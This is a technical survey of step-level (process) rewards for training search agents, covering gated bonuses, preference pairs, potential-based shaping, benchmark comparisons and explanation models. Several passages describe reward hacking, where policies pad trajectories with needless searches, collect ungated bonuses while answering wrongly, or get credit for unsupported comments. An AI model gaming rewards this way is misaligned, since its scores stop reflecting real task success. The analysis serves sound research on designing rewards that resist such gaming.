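| Starting policy | Outcome reward only | Outcome and step rewards |
|---|---|---|
| After the first stage | 42.6 | 47.0 |
| After fine-tuning on filtered steps | 46.7 | 49.2 |

Filtering alone adds 4.1 points and step rewards alone add 4.4. Together they add 6.6, less than the sum of their separate gains, so they seem to teach the model some of the same things. The paper compares the full system with the 42.6 baseline, so the gain it attributes to step rewards comes partly from the filter.

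### Paying for steps only when the answer is right

A gated reward, such as HiPRAG's bonus, gives credit for good steps only if the final answer is correct. C therefore gets no credit for finding the director. B gets a bonus, but a smaller one than A.

*Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (Liu, Mao and colleagues, 2026) tested gating directly. The policy writes three queries at a time and then condenses the retrieved passages into a "merge" block. It can earn two bonuses of 0.1 each, one for averaging more than two queries per search step and one for including the reference answer in a merge block. Both bonuses require the final answer to have an F1 above 0. The table shows the average EM of a 3-billion-parameter model over seven test sets.

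| Rewards | Average EM |
|---|---|
| Answer, plus bonuses if the answer is right | 41.6% |
| Answer only | 39.7% |
| Answer, plus bonuses computed for each search and averaged | 38.4% |
| Answer, plus bonuses whether or not the answer is right | 36.4% |

Ungated bonuses did worse than no bonuses. Any three queries earn the query bonus, so without the gate a policy can collect it while answering wrongly. Computing the bonuses for each search also hurt performance, perhaps because an early search, such as one for a film's director, is unlikely to find the final answer. These results are a good reason not to reward easy targets unconditionally. They are weaker evidence about a PRM's scores, which are harder to raise.

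The gate lets some wrong answers earn the bonuses. If the reference answer is "Kingdom of Norway", the wrong answer "Kingdom of Sweden" shares two of its three words and has an F1 of 0.67, so it qualifies.

The gain also depended on how Liu and colleagues combined the rewards. They used GDPO, a variant of GRPO that normalises each reward separately before adding them, much as ProRAG does. With GRPO, which adds the rewards before normalising them, the same gated bonuses gave an average EM of 38.4%, no better than the answer-only model trained with GDPO. Across four models, GDPO beat GRPO by 1.9 to 4.2 points. They attribute this gap to the query bonus, which rose quickly under GRPO while the other rewards improved more slowly.

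Separate normalisation also makes small rewards more influential. Suppose A and B both answer correctly, C doesn't, and only A earns a bonus of 0.1. If GRPO adds the rewards first, A's advantage is 0.81 and B's is 0.60. With separate normalisation and equal weights, A's is 2.12 and B's is 0, because the bonus now has the same spread as the answer reward. A developer who switches methods without adjusting the weights therefore changes how much the step scores count.

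The main drawback of gating is that it doesn't help on questions where every attempt fails, which is where credit for partial progress would be most useful. Other variants change when a step reward applies, as in VERITAS's delayed faithfulness reward, or how much each step counts, as in FaithRL's step weighting.

### Ranking alternatives for preference pairs

PRO-Step uses its scores to decide which of two steps the policy should prefer. Kim and colleagues build a search tree for each of 5,000 questions, with up to three alternatives at each point, and give every step the value

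$$V(s) = \bar{Q}(s) + \alpha\,\hat{r}(s)$$

$\bar{Q}$ is the average result of the trajectories below the step, with each answer's F1 multiplied by 0.9 for every level of depth. $\hat{r}$ is the PRM's score for the step, 1 for good and 0 for bad. Two sibling steps can form a preference pair for DPO if their values differ by more than 0.01.

Suppose A's and B's first steps both have a $\bar{Q}$ of 0.6. With $\alpha$ at 0.3, A's step has a value of 0.9 and B's has 0.6, so the policy learns to prefer A's. It would prefer B's only if B's $\bar{Q}$ were more than 0.3 higher than A's. Kim and colleagues chose this weight so that the verdict could break ties without overriding large differences in the answers. With $\alpha$ at 1, a sound step that always led to failure would have a higher value than an unsound step that always led to success, because the verdict would outweigh any difference in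 the answers' discounted F1.

The formula understates the PRM's influence. During the search, the PRM's score for a step also raises the totals of the steps before it, so $\bar{Q}$ already includes some PRM scores for later steps. $\alpha$ controls only the influence of the PRM's score for the step itself.

A further filter keeps a pair in the main training set only if the preferred step has an F1 of at least 0.2 and beats the other by at least 0.2. This excludes pairs in which a sound step and a lucky one have equal outcomes, even though the PRM adds information there that the final answer can't. Removing the filter increases the number of pairs from 15,877 to 39,578 but raises average EM only from 34.5 to 34.7. The extra pairs could still make the reasoning sounder, which EM doesn't measure.

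Kim and colleagues tried four values of $\alpha$, again averaging over five test sets.

| α | 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EM | 32.7 | 34.5 | 31.4 | 33.4 |
| F1 | 41.9 | 44.1 | 40.5 | 42.4 |

They conclude that the PRM's verdicts add useful supervision. But the scores rise, fall and rise again as the weight increases, and there is no obvious reason why 0.5 should be worse than both 0.3 and 1. The 1.8-point EM gain at 0.3 is smaller than the 3.1-point drop between 0.3 and 0.5. Differences between training runs could explain much of this pattern, and the paper's significance tests cover variation between questions but not between runs. ProRAG's smoother curve is better evidence for a moderate weight. Both papers report their sweeps on the same test sets as their main results, which probably makes the best setting look slightly better than it is.

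In PRO-Step, DPO on pairs of preferred and rejected steps gave an average EM of 34.5, compared with 30.2 for fine-tuning on the preferred steps alone. KTO, which labels each step as desirable or undesirable without pairing it with an alternative, reached 28.0. The rejected steps are therefore useful, at least when they are paired with better steps from the same point.

### Rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

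If every step adds a positive score, a model can increase its total reward by taking more steps. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a set of lecture slides, describes a 1998 experiment in which an agent learned to ride a simulated bicycle. The agent received a reward for riding toward the goal but no penalty for riding away, so it rode in circles around its starting point.

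The same can happen in search. If every step adds its score to the reward, A earns 1 + 0.9 + 0.9 = 2.8. Two needless searches scored at 0.5 each would raise this to 3.8. A trajectory with a wrong final answer and four steps scored at 0.75 each would earn 3.0, more than A's original 2.8. Using the mean instead of the sum reduces the problem, but a policy can still gain by adding steps that score above its current average. If B added two safe steps scored at 0.9 each, its mean would rise from 0.5 to 0.7 without fixing the original mistake. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) warns that repeated bonuses can favour longer attempts or delayed endings, and that even a one-time bonus can change which trajectories score best.

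*TIPS* (Xie, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) found that adding a small, simple bonus for every search call that worked made a search system less accurate. A 7-billion-parameter model trained with PPO on the answer alone averaged 37.3% exact match (EM) over seven test sets, but 29.5% with the bonus. On Bamboogle, EM fell from 35.4% to 11.2%.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of step reward that avoids this problem. It starts with a potential $\Phi(s)$, a number attached to each state $s$, which in a search system is the trajectory so far. Moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ earns the extra reward

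$$F(s, s') = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number of at most 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Over two steps, the discounted extra rewards add up to

$$\left[\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)\right] + \gamma\left[\gamma\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)\right] = \gamma^2\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The two terms with $\Phi(s_1)$ cancel. In a trajectory of $T$ steps, every intermediate term cancels in the same way, leaving $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$. If the potential at the end is always 0, the total is $-\Phi(s_0)$. All attempts at a question start from the same state, so they all gain or lose the same amount, and the ranking of policies stays the same.

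The argument also works from any later point. If $Q(s,a)$ is the expected future reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$, the extra rewards change it to $Q(s,a) - \Phi(s)$. The value of every action available in that state changes by the same amount, so the best action remains the best. Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about the problem, any other kind of addition can change the best policy in some problem, unless it only rescales the original reward.

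In the film example, let $\gamma$ be 1 and let the potential be the latest step's score, with 0 at the start and the end. A receives 0.9 for its first step and −0.9 for its last, while B receives 0.2 and −0.2, so both total 0. A needless search that leaves the potential at 0.9 adds no reward. A step in a detour can still receive a positive reward, as *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, but the policy can't increase its total by looping.

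A and B remain tied because they receive the same outcome reward and the potential-based rewards cancel as before. Potential-based rewards may help a policy learn faster to answer correctly, but they can't make sound reasoning a goal in its own right. A developer who wants the policy to prefer A has to use rewards that change which policy is best, and then needs another way to guard against needless steps.

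TIPS applies the theorem to search. Its potential is the log-probability that a frozen copy of the policy gives to any accepted answer. Xie, Thomas and colleagues usually refresh this copy every 200 updates. The score for each turn is the change in this potential multiplied by a weight. This closely resembles IGPO's information gain, but the theory behind TIPS also includes a final term that brings the potential to 0. The table shows two trajectories with a weight of 0.2.

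| Probability of "Norway" after each turn | Rewards for the turns | Closing term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 → 0.45 → 0.46 | 0.30, 0.00 | 0.16 | 0.46 |
| 0.10 → 0.05 | −0.14 | 0.60 | 0.46 |

The second trajectory gets a larger closing term because it ends further from certainty, and the guarantee depends on this difference. IGPO's gains have no closing term, so a policy can increase its total reward by making the right answer look likely, even if it then answers wrongly. StepSearch's coverage gain also lacks a closing term. Repeating a search can't increase that gain, but the total still depends on which passages the trajectory found.

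With TIPS, average EM rose from 37.3% to 41.7% for the 7-billion-parameter model and from 30.2% to 33.6% for a 3-billion-parameter one. Scoring the turns added about 12% to the computation in each training step.

The choice of potential and its weight had large effects on what the policy learned, although in theory neither should affect which policy is best. When a different model supplied the probabilities for the 7-billion-parameter policy, EM fell to 30.0% or 29.0%, well below the score from training on the answer alone. A moderate weight improved EM by 7% to 12% relative to PPO on three models, while a large one changed it by −3%, 0% and 3%. A version that rewarded only new highs in the potential, and so ignored drops, reached 35.2%, compared with 40.9% for the ordinary version.

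*Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026) explains how this can happen. The theorem concerns the best possible policy, but PPO learns from individual step rewards, short sums of them and normalised values. The shaping changes all of these, so it may lead to a worse policy long before training gets near the optimum.

The derivation in TIPS also makes its success harder to explain. In its experiments, PPO computes each advantage by subtracting the value function's prediction from the full sum of future rewards. Shaping changes that sum by an amount already fixed at the start of each turn, and an accurate value function's prediction would change by the same amount. The advantages would then be identical with and without shaping, so any benefit has to come from errors in the value function or from differences between the training code and the theory.

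GRPO can cancel out the shaping. If each attempt's reward includes all the potential-based rewards, every attempt at a question gains the same constant, and subtracting the group's mean removes it. Developers can keep a signal by normalising the changes in potential separately, but the theorem no longer covers the result. *TACO* (2026) uses this separate normalisation under GRPO to reward changes in potential when a model uses tools. It therefore presents the theorem as support for the form of its reward, and does not claim that the whole training process preserves the best policy.

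## Whether step rewards produce better answers

Supporters of step rewards expect them to produce more correct answers, or the same accuracy with less training, when the model, training questions and search engine stay the same. The direct test is to train the same starting model twice and change only the reward. Several papers include such a test, but their main results usually compare finished systems that also differ in the models that generated their training data, the examples used for initial fine-tuning and the training questions.

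### Comparisons between whole systems

Three papers compare complete systems on PopQA, HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA, MuSiQue and Bamboogle. The table gives average F1 scores from Zhang and colleagues (who built ReasonRAG), Kim and colleagues (who built PRO-Step) and *ProRAG*.

| System | Reward | ReasonRAG comparison | PRO-Step comparison | ProRAG comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | Answer only | 40.7 | 40.7 | 46.7 |
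| ReasonRAG | Steps | 42.3 | 41.0 | 42.3 |
| StepSearch | Steps and answer | – | 42.0 | – |
| HiPRAG | Steps and answer | – | – | 42.3 |
| PRO-Step | Steps and answer | – | 44.1 | – |
| ProRAG | Steps and answer | – | – | 49.2 |

Each new system comes first in its own comparison. The results for ReasonRAG against Search-R1 conflict. ReasonRAG is 1.6 points ahead in the first comparison, almost level in the second and 4.4 points behind in the third.

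The third result is probably a mistake. *ProRAG* lists Qwen3-8B as the model for every baseline, but its ReasonRAG scores exactly match those that Zhang and colleagues published for Qwen2.5-7B, in both EM and F1 on all five test sets. A rerun on a different model would not produce identical scores, so the comparison seems to be between ReasonRAG on an older model and Search-R1 on a newer one. If HiPRAG's scores do come from Qwen3-8B, its 4.4-point deficit shows that a step-trained system can score below an outcome-trained one. Wu and colleagues had found that HiPRAG's bonus raised accuracy by six points when nothing else changed, so a reward can improve a system without raising its scores above those of another system.

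The strength of the Search-R1 baseline also varies. Zhang and colleagues ran a public version that started from the instruction-tuned model, without retraining it, and its average EM was 32.8%. Kim and colleagues report 32.0%. The best 7-billion-parameter version in the original Search-R1 paper, which started from the base model, averages 38.0% on the same five datasets, higher than ReasonRAG's 34.4% or PRO-Step's 34.5%. The original paper used a different retriever, so this doesn't prove that Search-R1 would score higher under the same conditions, but the choice of version could matter as much as the reward.

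The models also trained on different questions. ReasonRAG and PRO-Step used questions from 2WikiMultiHopQA, while the public Search-R1 model used Natural Questions and HotpotQA. PRO-Step beats Search-R1 by 9.2 EM points on 2WikiMultiHopQA and by 3.2 on Bamboogle, a gap of four questions. On the other three datasets, the difference ranges from −0.5 to +0.9 points, and Kim and colleagues found none of those differences statistically significant.

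On 2WikiMultiHopQA, PRO-Step was 12.1 points more accurate than Search-R1 when the first search succeeded, and 5.4 points more accurate when the first search missed the needed passage but a later one found it. PRO-Step may therefore recover better from failed searches, but recovery can't be the main source of its lead. The comparison is approximate because the two systems failed on different questions.

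The format of the training text can matter more than any of these rewards. In one experiment, Kim and colleagues had the base model rewrite failed trajectories with the PRM's criticism in its prompt, and added the results to PRO-Step's preference pairs. The policy's accuracy at telling preferred steps from rejected ones in training rose from 81% to 91%, but its average EM on the test sets fell from 34.5% to 23.8%. The researchers attribute the drop to the rewritten thoughts, which discussed criticism that the policy doesn't receive when answering real questions.

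*GRASP* (Gandhi, Lee and colleagues, 2026) changed even more at once. Its 3-billion-parameter agent can search by meaning or keyword, which returns single sentences, and can then request the paragraph around a sentence. The reward covers the answer, the paragraphs the agent reads, its use of both search tools and its speed. On HotpotQA the agent reached an F1 of 66%, against 56% for a public Search-R1 model. Removing the paragraph-reading tool and the reward for using it lowered F1 by 14.7 points in a smaller training run. Gandhi and colleagues report no version with the same tools and only an answer reward, so the ten-point lead could come entirely from the tools.

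### Runs that isolate the step reward

The next table compares outcome-only versions of the three systems with versions that add step rewards. All scores are average F1 over the same five test sets.

| System | Other differences between the two versions | Outcome only | With step rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReasonRAG, 5,000 questions each | Training algorithm and source of the trajectories | 28.9 | 42.3 |
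| ReasonRAG, 10,000 questions against 5,000 | The same, plus twice the questions for the outcome version | 39.9 | 42.3 |
| PRO-Step | None | 41.9 | 44.1 |
| ProRAG, after fine-tuning on filtered steps | None | 46.7 | 49.2 |
| ProRAG, without the filtered steps | None | 41.0 | 47.0 |

The 13-point gap in the first row is a poor estimate of what step rewards add. Zhang and colleagues trained the outcome version by Search-R1's method, and with 5,000 questions it did worse than the untrained policy, which scored 32.8. Doubling the questions added 11 points, which suggests that the smaller run stopped too early or went wrong in some other way. The outcome versions also learned from the policy's own attempts, while ReasonRAG learned by DPO from steps that GPT-4o had written. Imitating GPT-4o doesn't explain the gain by itself, since fine-tuning on only the preferred steps gave 32.0, no better than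 the untrained policy. The outcome versions' EM scores on Bamboogle, 17.5% and 30.7%, may be averages or misprints, because a single run on 125 questions, each worth 0.8 points, can't produce either number.

PRO-Step offers a cleaner test because Kim and colleagues built two sets of preference pairs from the same search trees, one with the PRM's verdicts and one without. The verdicts added 2.2 F1 points, about two thirds of PRO-Step's lead over Search-R1. The version without a PRM also beat Search-R1, for instance by 6.5 EM points on 2WikiMultiHopQA, where the PRM added another 2.7.

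The scores only partly support Kim and colleagues' claim that the PRM helps most with multi-hop reasoning. It added 2.0 EM points on both single-hop PopQA and multi-hop HotpotQA, but only 0.2 on MuSiQue, the hardest set. Overall, removing the PRM lowered EM by 1.8 points. An ordinary design change, reducing the number of alternatives at each point in the search tree from three to two, lowered it by 1.9.

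The most direct comparison for ProRAG is its weight sweep, in which the best step-reward weight scored 2.5 points higher than no step reward. The version with no step reward only matched Search-R1, so ProRAG's warm-up and filtering alone gave it no advantage. Without the filtering, the step reward added 6.0 points. *ProRAG* reports an average of 42.6 for the outcome-only version at that stage, which would make the gain 4.4 points, but the five scores it lists average 41.0.

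More than half of those 6.0 points come from PopQA, where F1 rose from 34.8 to 51.7. Search-R1 scored 50.1 on PopQA with an outcome reward, so answering single-hop questions doesn't require step rewards. The step rewards may have made up for a weakness in this outcome-only run, which started from a model trained to imitate multi-hop reasoning.

Most of ProRAG's lead over Search-R1 on MuSiQue, 34.1 to 29.5, was present before training used the process reward model. The policy scored 32.5 after the first stage, when it had only imitated GPT-4o's reasoning on MuSiQue's training questions. The later stages, including the process reward model, added 1.6 points. *ProRAG* nevertheless cites the full 4.6-point lead as evidence that long chains of reasoning need step-level checking.

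Earlier work that computed step rewards from rules, probabilities or prompted judges also found improvements. StepSearch, IGPO, HiPRAG and TIPS each gained between four and eight points over the same 7-billion-parameter model trained with only an outcome reward, though each used its own measures and test sets. Badly chosen step rewards do harm, as the bonus for search calls did in the TIPS experiments, so the evidence favours only particular step rewards. Nearly all of it comes from the developers of those rewards, who had more reason to tune the new reward than the baseline. A weak baseline, like the 5,000-question run, makes any addition look good.

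### Small test sets and single training runs

Gains of two or three points are small enough for the test sets to matter. A score of 36% on Bamboogle has a margin of error of about eight points either way, but Bamboogle makes up a fifth of each five-set average, so in PRO-Step's tests one Bamboogle question affects the average as much as 114 PopQA questions.

Kim and colleagues resampled the questions many times and recalculated the averages to estimate 95% confidence intervals. PRO-Step's EM lead was 2.5 points over Search-R1 (1.0 to 4.1) and 1.4 points over StepSearch (−0.3 to 3.0), so the lead over StepSearch could be due to chance.

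These intervals don't include the variation between training runs. Reinforcement learning and DPO both depend on random choices, such as the order of the examples, and two runs can differ by a point or more. Kim and colleagues tested one trained model per setting. Three to five runs each with and without the PRM would show whether the 1.8-point effect is reliable, and would be more informative than another baseline.

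### Data efficiency and the cost of labels

Zhang and colleagues emphasise that ReasonRAG beat Search-R1 with 5,000 training questions, compared with 90,000 for Search-R1. Kim and colleagues likewise argue that PRO-Step beat Search-R1 with 5,000 questions, but they put Search-R1's total at about 170,000.

But Search-R1 may not have needed most of its training questions. Zhang and colleagues' outcome-only version scored 39.9 with 10,000 questions, and the public Search-R1 model scored 40.7 with nine times as many, so most of the benefit of outcome training seems to come early. The more relevant comparison is between 5,000 questions with step labels and 10,000 without. The step-trained policy still leads by 2.4 points there, but using half as many questions is a much smaller saving than eighteenfold.

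The question counts also leave out the work of making the labels.

| System | Questions in the last training stage | Work done beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| ReasonRAG | About 5,000 | GPT-4o searches trees for 9,000 questions, and about half of the questions yield usable pairs |
| PRO-Step | About 2,900, filtered from 5,000 | A 32-billion-parameter model labels 31,728 trajectories; tree search then runs 64 rounds for each of the 5,000 questions, or 320,000 in all |
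| ProRAG | 10,000 | GPT-4o writes reasoning for 109,000 warm-up examples and compares 8,255 pairs of steps; tree search runs 145,600 simulations; the PRM selects 105,000 examples for fine-tuning |

Zhang and colleagues plot accuracy against GPU hours and find that ReasonRAG learns faster than Search-R1 on the same hardware. These hours can't include GPT-4o's computation, which ran on OpenAI's computers. They acknowledge as a limitation that step-level labels take longer to collect than outcome labels.

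Whether the labels are worth their cost depends on how often developers can reuse them. A lab that trains many similar policies can spread the cost over all of them, but only if the labels still suit each new model. TreePS-RAG tried ReasonRAG's pairs on Qwen3-8B and found that they did not suit it. TreePS-RAG's own method avoids most of the cost.

### Outcome supervision in theory

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, study how much data process supervision and outcome supervision each require in principle. They assume that every step has a true reward and that the outcome is the sum of these rewards over a trajectory of $H$ steps. The learner receives the reward for each step under process supervision, but only the sum under outcome supervision.

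Their method converts the second kind of data into the first. It finds the step-reward function $\hat{r}$ whose sums come closest to the recorded outcomes, fills in the missing step rewards with it, and hands the data to an algorithm that learns from step rewards. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the error in what $\hat{r}$ predicts for a policy's average outcome is at most a constant times

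$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}}$$

where $n$ is the number of recorded trajectories and $|\mathcal{R}|$ is the number of reward functions under consideration. $C$ measures coverage. It is the largest ratio between how often the policy takes some action in some state and how often the policy that collected the data did so. Learning from step rewards also requires an amount of data that grows with $C$. The extra cost of seeing only outcomes is therefore at most polynomial in $H$, meaning that it grows like a fixed power of the number of steps and not exponentially.

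The result is surprising because errors at different steps could cancel. If $\hat{r}$ overrates the first step by 0.3 and underrates the second by 0.3, the sum is still right. But suppose that either of two searches can reveal a film's director, and either of two later searches can then find the director's birthplace. If $\hat{r}$ overrates only one of the opening searches, the sums will be wrong for some trajectories, because an error in the later searches that offsets this one would make the sums wrong for the other opening. Errors leave every sum right only if they shift both opening searches by the same amount and both later searches by that amount in the opposite direction, so they don't change which search scores higher at either step.

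This argument works only if different trajectories pass through the same state. In a language model, the state is normally the whole text so far, so two trajectories that found the director by different searches can't reach the same state afterwards. Jia and colleagues point out that coverage of states and actions then becomes coverage of entire trajectories, which can be exponentially worse. If a new policy is twice as likely as the old one to choose each step of a particular trajectory, it is 16 times as likely to produce the whole trajectory if there are four steps, and about a million times as likely if there are twenty. A neural network may treat similar texts alike and so regain some of the benefit of shared states, but the bound doesn't account for that.

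The theorem also compares two views of the same reward, so it doesn't cover a step reward for something the outcome leaves out, such as soundness. *The Critical Horizon* (2026) states that a learner with only outcomes can judge a step's validity only through differences in how trajectories end. If trajectory B's mistake leads to "Norway" as often as the correct step does, no amount of outcome data will reveal the mistake.

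Even when its assumptions hold, the theorem allows process supervision to reduce the number of examples needed by a polynomial factor, which can be large in practice. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) derives a gap that grows as $n/\log n$ for a chain of $n$ steps when the learner has to work out from the final answer which step went wrong. By this formula, process supervision needs about 6.7 times fewer examples for 20 steps and about 21.7 times fewer for 100. This is compatible with the theorem, which rules out only a much faster-growing gap. For four steps the formula gives about 2.9, but it may not be accurate for such short chains because it comes from a result about long ones.

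The theorem also assumes that the true reward function is among the candidates and that the learning algorithm finds a nearly optimal policy. Jia and colleagues conclude that any gap in practice probably comes from the algorithms, not from a lack of information in the outcomes. That is a reason to look for better algorithms, but developers currently use PPO and GRPO, and GRPO doesn't estimate how much each step contributed to the reward. Step rewards could help with this, even if a better algorithm would make them unnecessary.

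A second theorem in the paper shows that, when rewards are computed from rollouts, rewarding each step by the change it makes to the chance of success leaves the best policy unchanged, while rewarding it by the chance itself can favour a worse policy. Suppose that in trajectory C the chance of a right answer starts at 0.5, rises to 0.75 when the policy finds the director and falls to 0 when it misreads the page. The changes, 0.25 and −0.75, add up to the outcome minus the starting chance, so the ranking of policies stays the same, as with potential-based rewards. The chances after each step add up to 0.75, which is a substantial reward for a wrong answer.

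### Larger models and web research

Nearly all the training results come from models with 3 to 8 billion parameters that search a fixed copy of Wikipedia for a few steps. Agents that do research on the open web use larger models, take many more steps and read much longer pages.

Step rewards have helped larger models less. PRO-Step's lead over Search-R1 was 6.5 F1 points with 3 billion parameters and 3.4 with 7 billion, and the gains from StepSearch and IGPO also shrank as the model grew. The trend for PRO-Step is uncertain because part of the 3-billion-parameter model's lead comes from a larger teacher. DPO alone left that model at an EM of 12.4%, so Kim and colleagues had to train it first on trajectories from the 7-billion-parameter policy. Longer tasks favor step rewards, since a single reward gives less guidance when it covers 40 steps than when it covers four.

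Lee, Prasad and colleagues (2025) tested step scores on larger agents and harder tasks in *PRInTS*. They trained a 4-billion-parameter PRM to predict how much a step changes the share of rollouts that end correctly, the kind of reward that the second theorem supports. The agent proposes four next steps, the PRM analyzes each in writing and scores it, and the agent carries out the highest-scoring one. The PRM also keeps a running summary of the trajectory so it doesn't have to reread every page. The tests used FRAMES, GAIA and WebWalkerQA, three sets of questions that require long searches. Results are percentages of correct answers, averaged over three runs.

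| Agent | Test sets | Agent alone | With the PRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | All three | 29.5 | 38.8 |
| Tongyi DeepResearch, 30 billion parameters | All three | 62.9 | 66.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | GAIA | 40.0 | 44.0 |

A small scorer can therefore help a much larger agent, including one already specialised for web research. The PRM eliminated about 13% of Qwen3-32B's errors, 11% of Tongyi DeepResearch's and 7% of Gemini's. Some of the benefit comes from having four steps to choose from. When Qwen3-32B used its own confidence to choose among them, it reached 32.8 without a trained scorer, although the same method lowered Tongyi DeepResearch's score to 55.0. The form of the score also mattered. Another PRM, trained on the same data to label steps only as good or bad, raised Qwen3-32B's score to just 31.0.

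Accuracy was lower when the PRM received the full history of a long trajectory, a problem that short Wikipedia searches largely avoid. On FRAMES and the two easier levels of GAIA, accuracy was 47.2% when the PRM worked from its summary and 39.5% when it received the full history. A PRM that works well over four steps may therefore fail over forty because its input is too long.

Accuracy rose as the number of candidates increased to eight, but declined at 16. Lee and colleagues found that the PRM increasingly scored steps that appeared to offer new information above steps that gave the right answer, so the agent kept searching until it reached its step limit. A policy trained on these scores might also learn to keep searching. They left training for future work because of the compute it requires, so their results support using step scores to choose among steps, but not yet as rewards for training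 large agents.

The best-known evidence from mathematics also comes from selecting answers rather than training a model with the rewards. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman and colleagues trained reward models on the same solutions, labeling either each step or only the outcome, and had each model pick the best of 500 new solutions. The models trained on step labels picked correct answers more often at every amount of training data. But selection only requires ranking solutions from a fixed model, whereas a training reward has to stay accurate while the policy changes in response to it.

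## Whether step scoring makes the reasoning easier to understand

Some developers expect step scoring to make a system more interpretable as well as more accurate. Zhang and colleagues, for example, credit ReasonRAG with better interpretability, but they base this on their own reading of three trajectories. Testing such a claim requires defining what readers should gain.

Legibility is how easily a reader can follow the written reasoning. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) grades it from 0 to 4, based on whether a person with the user's language skills could follow the text without outside help. Wrong or confused reasoning can still get the top grade. A separate grade, coverage, measures whether the text contains every step needed to reach the answer. Trajectory B would do well on both. It names a person as the film's director, finds that person's birthplace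 and answers "Norway". These steps are easy to follow, and a reader with the film's page can quickly spot the mistake.

### Labelled steps, scores and explanations

"Interpretability" refers to three features of these systems: reasoning divided into labelled steps, a score that shows where an attempt went wrong, and a written explanation of that score.

PRO-Step's steps are labelled because its prompt requires the policy to put its thoughts, queries and answers between tags. *Beyond Correctness* reports that Search-R1, which was trained only on final answers, produces the same kinds of blocks. The tags help a reader by separating what the policy wrote from what the retriever returned, but a developer can use them without scoring any steps.

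Scores can show a person checking a trajectory where the reasoning went wrong, which the format alone doesn't do. In an example from Kim and colleagues, a baseline system was asked about Vernon Sewell, confused him with John Sewell, and answered wrongly. PRO-Step's PRM marks such a mix-up as bad. However, PRO-Step can answer questions with the policy alone, so its users receive much the same tagged text as users of Search-R1, without scores, unless a developer also runs the PRM.

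Readers also can't tell from a score alone what is wrong with a step. If B's first step scores 0.2, it may be about the wrong person, its query may be vague, or the retrieved passage may be unhelpful. If the scorer was trained on step values, the step may have no fault, because a sound step on a very hard question also has a low value.

PRO-Step and ReARTeR both produce written explanations. PRO-Step's PRM writes an explanation before giving its verdict, while ReARTeR's PRM gives only a number, which a second model then explains.

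### How ReARTeR explains and revises a step

Sun and colleagues call this second model a process explanation model. It is a fine-tuned language model with 3 billion parameters, and it works while the system is answering a question:

1. The policy proposes three versions of the next step, and the PRM scores them.
2. If the best version scores above 0.5, the system adds it to the trajectory.
3. Otherwise, the explanation model receives the trajectory, the best version and its score, and comments on what is wrong.
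4. The policy rewrites the step using the comment and the score, and the system adds the new version.

The published procedure doesn't check that the revised step scores higher than the original, so it relies on the comment being good. An off-the-shelf language model often gave unhelpful comments, so Sun and colleagues trained the explanation model on the results of its own advice. For each low-scoring step, they recorded the PRM's score before the revision, $r_1$, and after it, $r_2$. They labeled the comment good if $r_2 > r_1$ and bad if $r_2 < r_1$, and discarded ties, which left 769 training examples.

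They then trained the model on these examples with KTO, which doesn't need pairs. Each bad comment has the weight

$$\lambda = \lambda_0\, e^{\,r_1 - r_2}$$

where $\lambda_0$ is a constant. A comment that lowers a score from 0.4 to 0.1 has a weight of $1.35\lambda_0$, compared with $1.05\lambda_0$ for one that lowers it to 0.35.

Suppose the PRM gives B's first step 0.2. The explanation model generates a comment that the film's page lists a different director. The policy then corrects the name and the new step scores 0.9, so the comment becomes a good example.

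Before this training, about half of the revisions raised the score, and a considerably larger share did afterwards. Neither figure means much unless we know how often a second attempt would score higher without any comment, because a low score can reflect an unlucky first attempt.

### What the comments add to accuracy

An ablation provides a better comparison, though it compares final answers rather than step scores. Sun and colleagues ran ReARTeR without revisions, with revisions based only on the PRM's score, and with revisions based on the score and a comment. The table gives the percentage of answers that GPT-4o judged correct when GPT-4o-mini was the policy model.

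| Test set | No revision | Score only | Score and comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 46.6 | 48.4 | 53.4 |
| HotpotQA | 45.6 | 46.2 | 50.6 |
| Bamboogle | 52.2 | 53.2 | 54.4 |
| MuSiQue | 27.6 | 28.6 | 30.2 |

Revising from the score alone added about one point on average, and including the comment added another three. With Llama-3.1-8B as the policy, the comment added 1.8 to 3.8 points, but revising from the score alone was slightly worse than not revising. A step's score alone apparently doesn't help a policy much in revising it.

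The largest gain, five points on 2WikiMultiHopQA, amounts to 25 questions out of 500. The gain there was only 2.2 points on a simpler measure, whether the output contains the reference answer. But the comments helped in all 16 comparisons across the two policies, four test sets and two measures, so the effect is probably real.

Revision was also the most valuable part of the answer-time system for GPT-4o-mini. Removing it lowered the score by 4.2 points on average, compared with 3.2 for sampling one version of each step instead of three. The complete system scored 2 to 9 points higher on five test sets than CR-Planner, an earlier method that also uses PRMs while answering, without training GPT-4o-mini itself.

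These results show that the comments are useful to the policy. A person reading them also needs them to be true.

### Whether the comments are true

ReARTeR's training rewards a comment for raising a score, whether or not the comment is accurate. An accurate diagnosis will often be the best way to raise the score, which is the main argument for the method, but an inaccurate comment can raise it too. Suppose the policy can't find the director's birthplace, and the explanation model comments that the director is Norwegian, with no support from any passage. If the policy copies this into its step, rollouts from that step will reach "Norway" more often. A PRM trained on rollouts is then likely to score the step higher, so the false comment counts as good. Training can also count an accurate comment as bad, which happens when the policy revises the step badly.

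The comments are also weak evidence of why the PRM gave a particular score. The explanation model receives the score but no information about how the PRM computed it, so the reason it gives is a guess.

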